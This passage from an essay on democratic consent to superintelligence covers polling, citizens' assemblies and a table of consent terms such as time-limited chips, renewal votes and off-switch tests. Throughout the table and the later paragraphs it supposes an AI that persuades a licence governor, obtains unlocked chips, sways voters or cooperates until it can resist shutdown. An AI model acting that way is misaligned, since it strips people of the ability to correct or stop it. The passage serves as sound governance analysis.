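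The 64 percent is harder to interpret because the wording combines people who would accept a safe superintelligence with people who would never accept one, and the two groups disagree about whether humanity could ever consent. Support for waiting until superintelligence is safe is also not very surprising, since few people would want an unsafe machine. The sponsor was campaigning for a ban, which is a reason to look for similar results from pollsters with no stake in the answer. The survey also covered only Americans, many of whom had probably thought little about the subject.

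A citizens' assembly could give people time to learn about the risks. A government might choose 100 people by lot, have them question experts for several months, and ask what risks they would accept for faster progress. Critics could object that a few months is too short to master the subject, and that members would mostly defer to the experts. Members might also answer as amateur policymakers instead of saying what they want for their own lives, though this seems fixable, since the organisers could ask for both their policy views and their personal wishes. Because 100 people cannot consent for 8 billion, the assembly's conclusions would be better used as advice to voters, who could read why its members had changed their minds.

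### What an advance consent could contain

People willing to go ahead could give permission with conditions. The draft below addresses the objection that nobody can consent to an AI without limits. It covers an AI that designs medicines and crops, and it forbids anything people have not clearly permitted.

| Term | What it might require | Would it still work if the AI stopped cooperating? |
|---|---|---|
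| Scope | The AI may design medicines and crops. Any other task needs a new vote. | Not reliably. People could stop an obvious breach if they controlled its equipment, but they might miss a subtle one. |
| Time limit | Permission ends after five years, and the AI's chips then stop working. | Perhaps, as long as people controlled every chip it could use. |
| Detectable harms | Human staff count deaths, hunger and lost legal rights. A rise above an agreed level ends the permission. | People could still count the harms, but they might be unable to stop the AI. |
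| Renewal | Two thirds of voters must agree, after three months in which the AI takes no part in the debate. | Only if it had not already shaped what voters believed. |
| A usable way out | People keep enough trained staff and equipment to grow food, treat patients and run power grids without the AI. | Only if the AI did not prevent them from using these. |
| Successors | The AI may not help build a more capable one without a separate vote. | Probably not, unless people controlled the chips it would need. |

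The time limit may be the easiest term to build into a machine. Aguirre describes chips that would perform only a licensed amount of computing and then need new permission from a "governor", which by default would be the company that sold them. If nobody renewed the permission, the AI would stop. This is safer than requiring people to act to stop it, because they might be too divided, distracted or afraid. But an AI could persuade the governor to renew the licence, or obtain chips without the lock. A company with a financial interest in renewal would also be a poor governor.

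Renewal matters even if the AI behaves perfectly, because an old permission would eventually bind people who never had a chance to refuse it. Thomas Jefferson raised this problem about constitutions in a 1789 letter to James Madison. Using mortality tables, he estimated that half the adults alive at any time would die within a little under nineteen years, and concluded that every constitution should expire after nineteen. Renewal every five years would give young adults a say much sooner and give voters regular practice in refusing, though they might stop taking the vote seriously after approving several renewals in a row.

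The ability to switch the AI off needs testing before people rely on it. A country could switch the AI off in one region for a week each year and see whether its hospitals and farms still worked. If patients died because nobody remembered how to do without the AI, the voters' consent would no longer be voluntary in any useful sense. They would be like Hume's passenger, who can leave the ship only by jumping into the sea and drowning. A successful test would show that people could manage without the AI, but not that the AI would let them, because an AI that planned to resist might cooperate until it was strong enough to win.

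People would also need to notice a harm soon enough to limit their losses, which is harder when the AI thinks much faster than they do. Aguirre imagines a chief executive whose staff works at a hundred times her speed. An AI that fast could do more than eight years' worth of thinking during a month-long debate about whether to stop it. The terms would therefore have to let a small group suspend the AI immediately, with the vote held afterwards.

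Aguirre doubts that written terms could control a superintelligence at all. He compares a person in charge of a superintelligence to a fern in charge of General Motors. Even if the company's bylaws required it to do what the fern wanted, the fern could not tell whether anyone was following them or stop anyone from rewriting them. A superintelligence that cared about keeping its word might obey every term for centuries. But people would then be relying on its character, and voters should know this before they agree.

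Terms that bind the builders are easier to enforce, because a court can fine a company or jail its directors. Aguirre suggests legal limits of 10²⁷ calculations for training an AI and 10²⁰ a second for running it, with an international agency to check that companies comply. The agency could raise the limits given strong guarantees of safety, or lower them as better methods let companies do more with the same computing power. Voters could use limits like these to give permission in stages. They would approve a modest increase, see what the new systems did, and decide again while they could still refuse.

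Nobody knows which increase in AI capability would produce the first AI that people could not stop. A government might think it was approving the third increase of ten when it was approving the last one it would control. It could reduce this danger by keeping the increases small and requiring the builders to show, before each one, that people could still switch the system off. If the builders could not show this, the government would have to treat the next vote as possibly the last, and tell the voters so.
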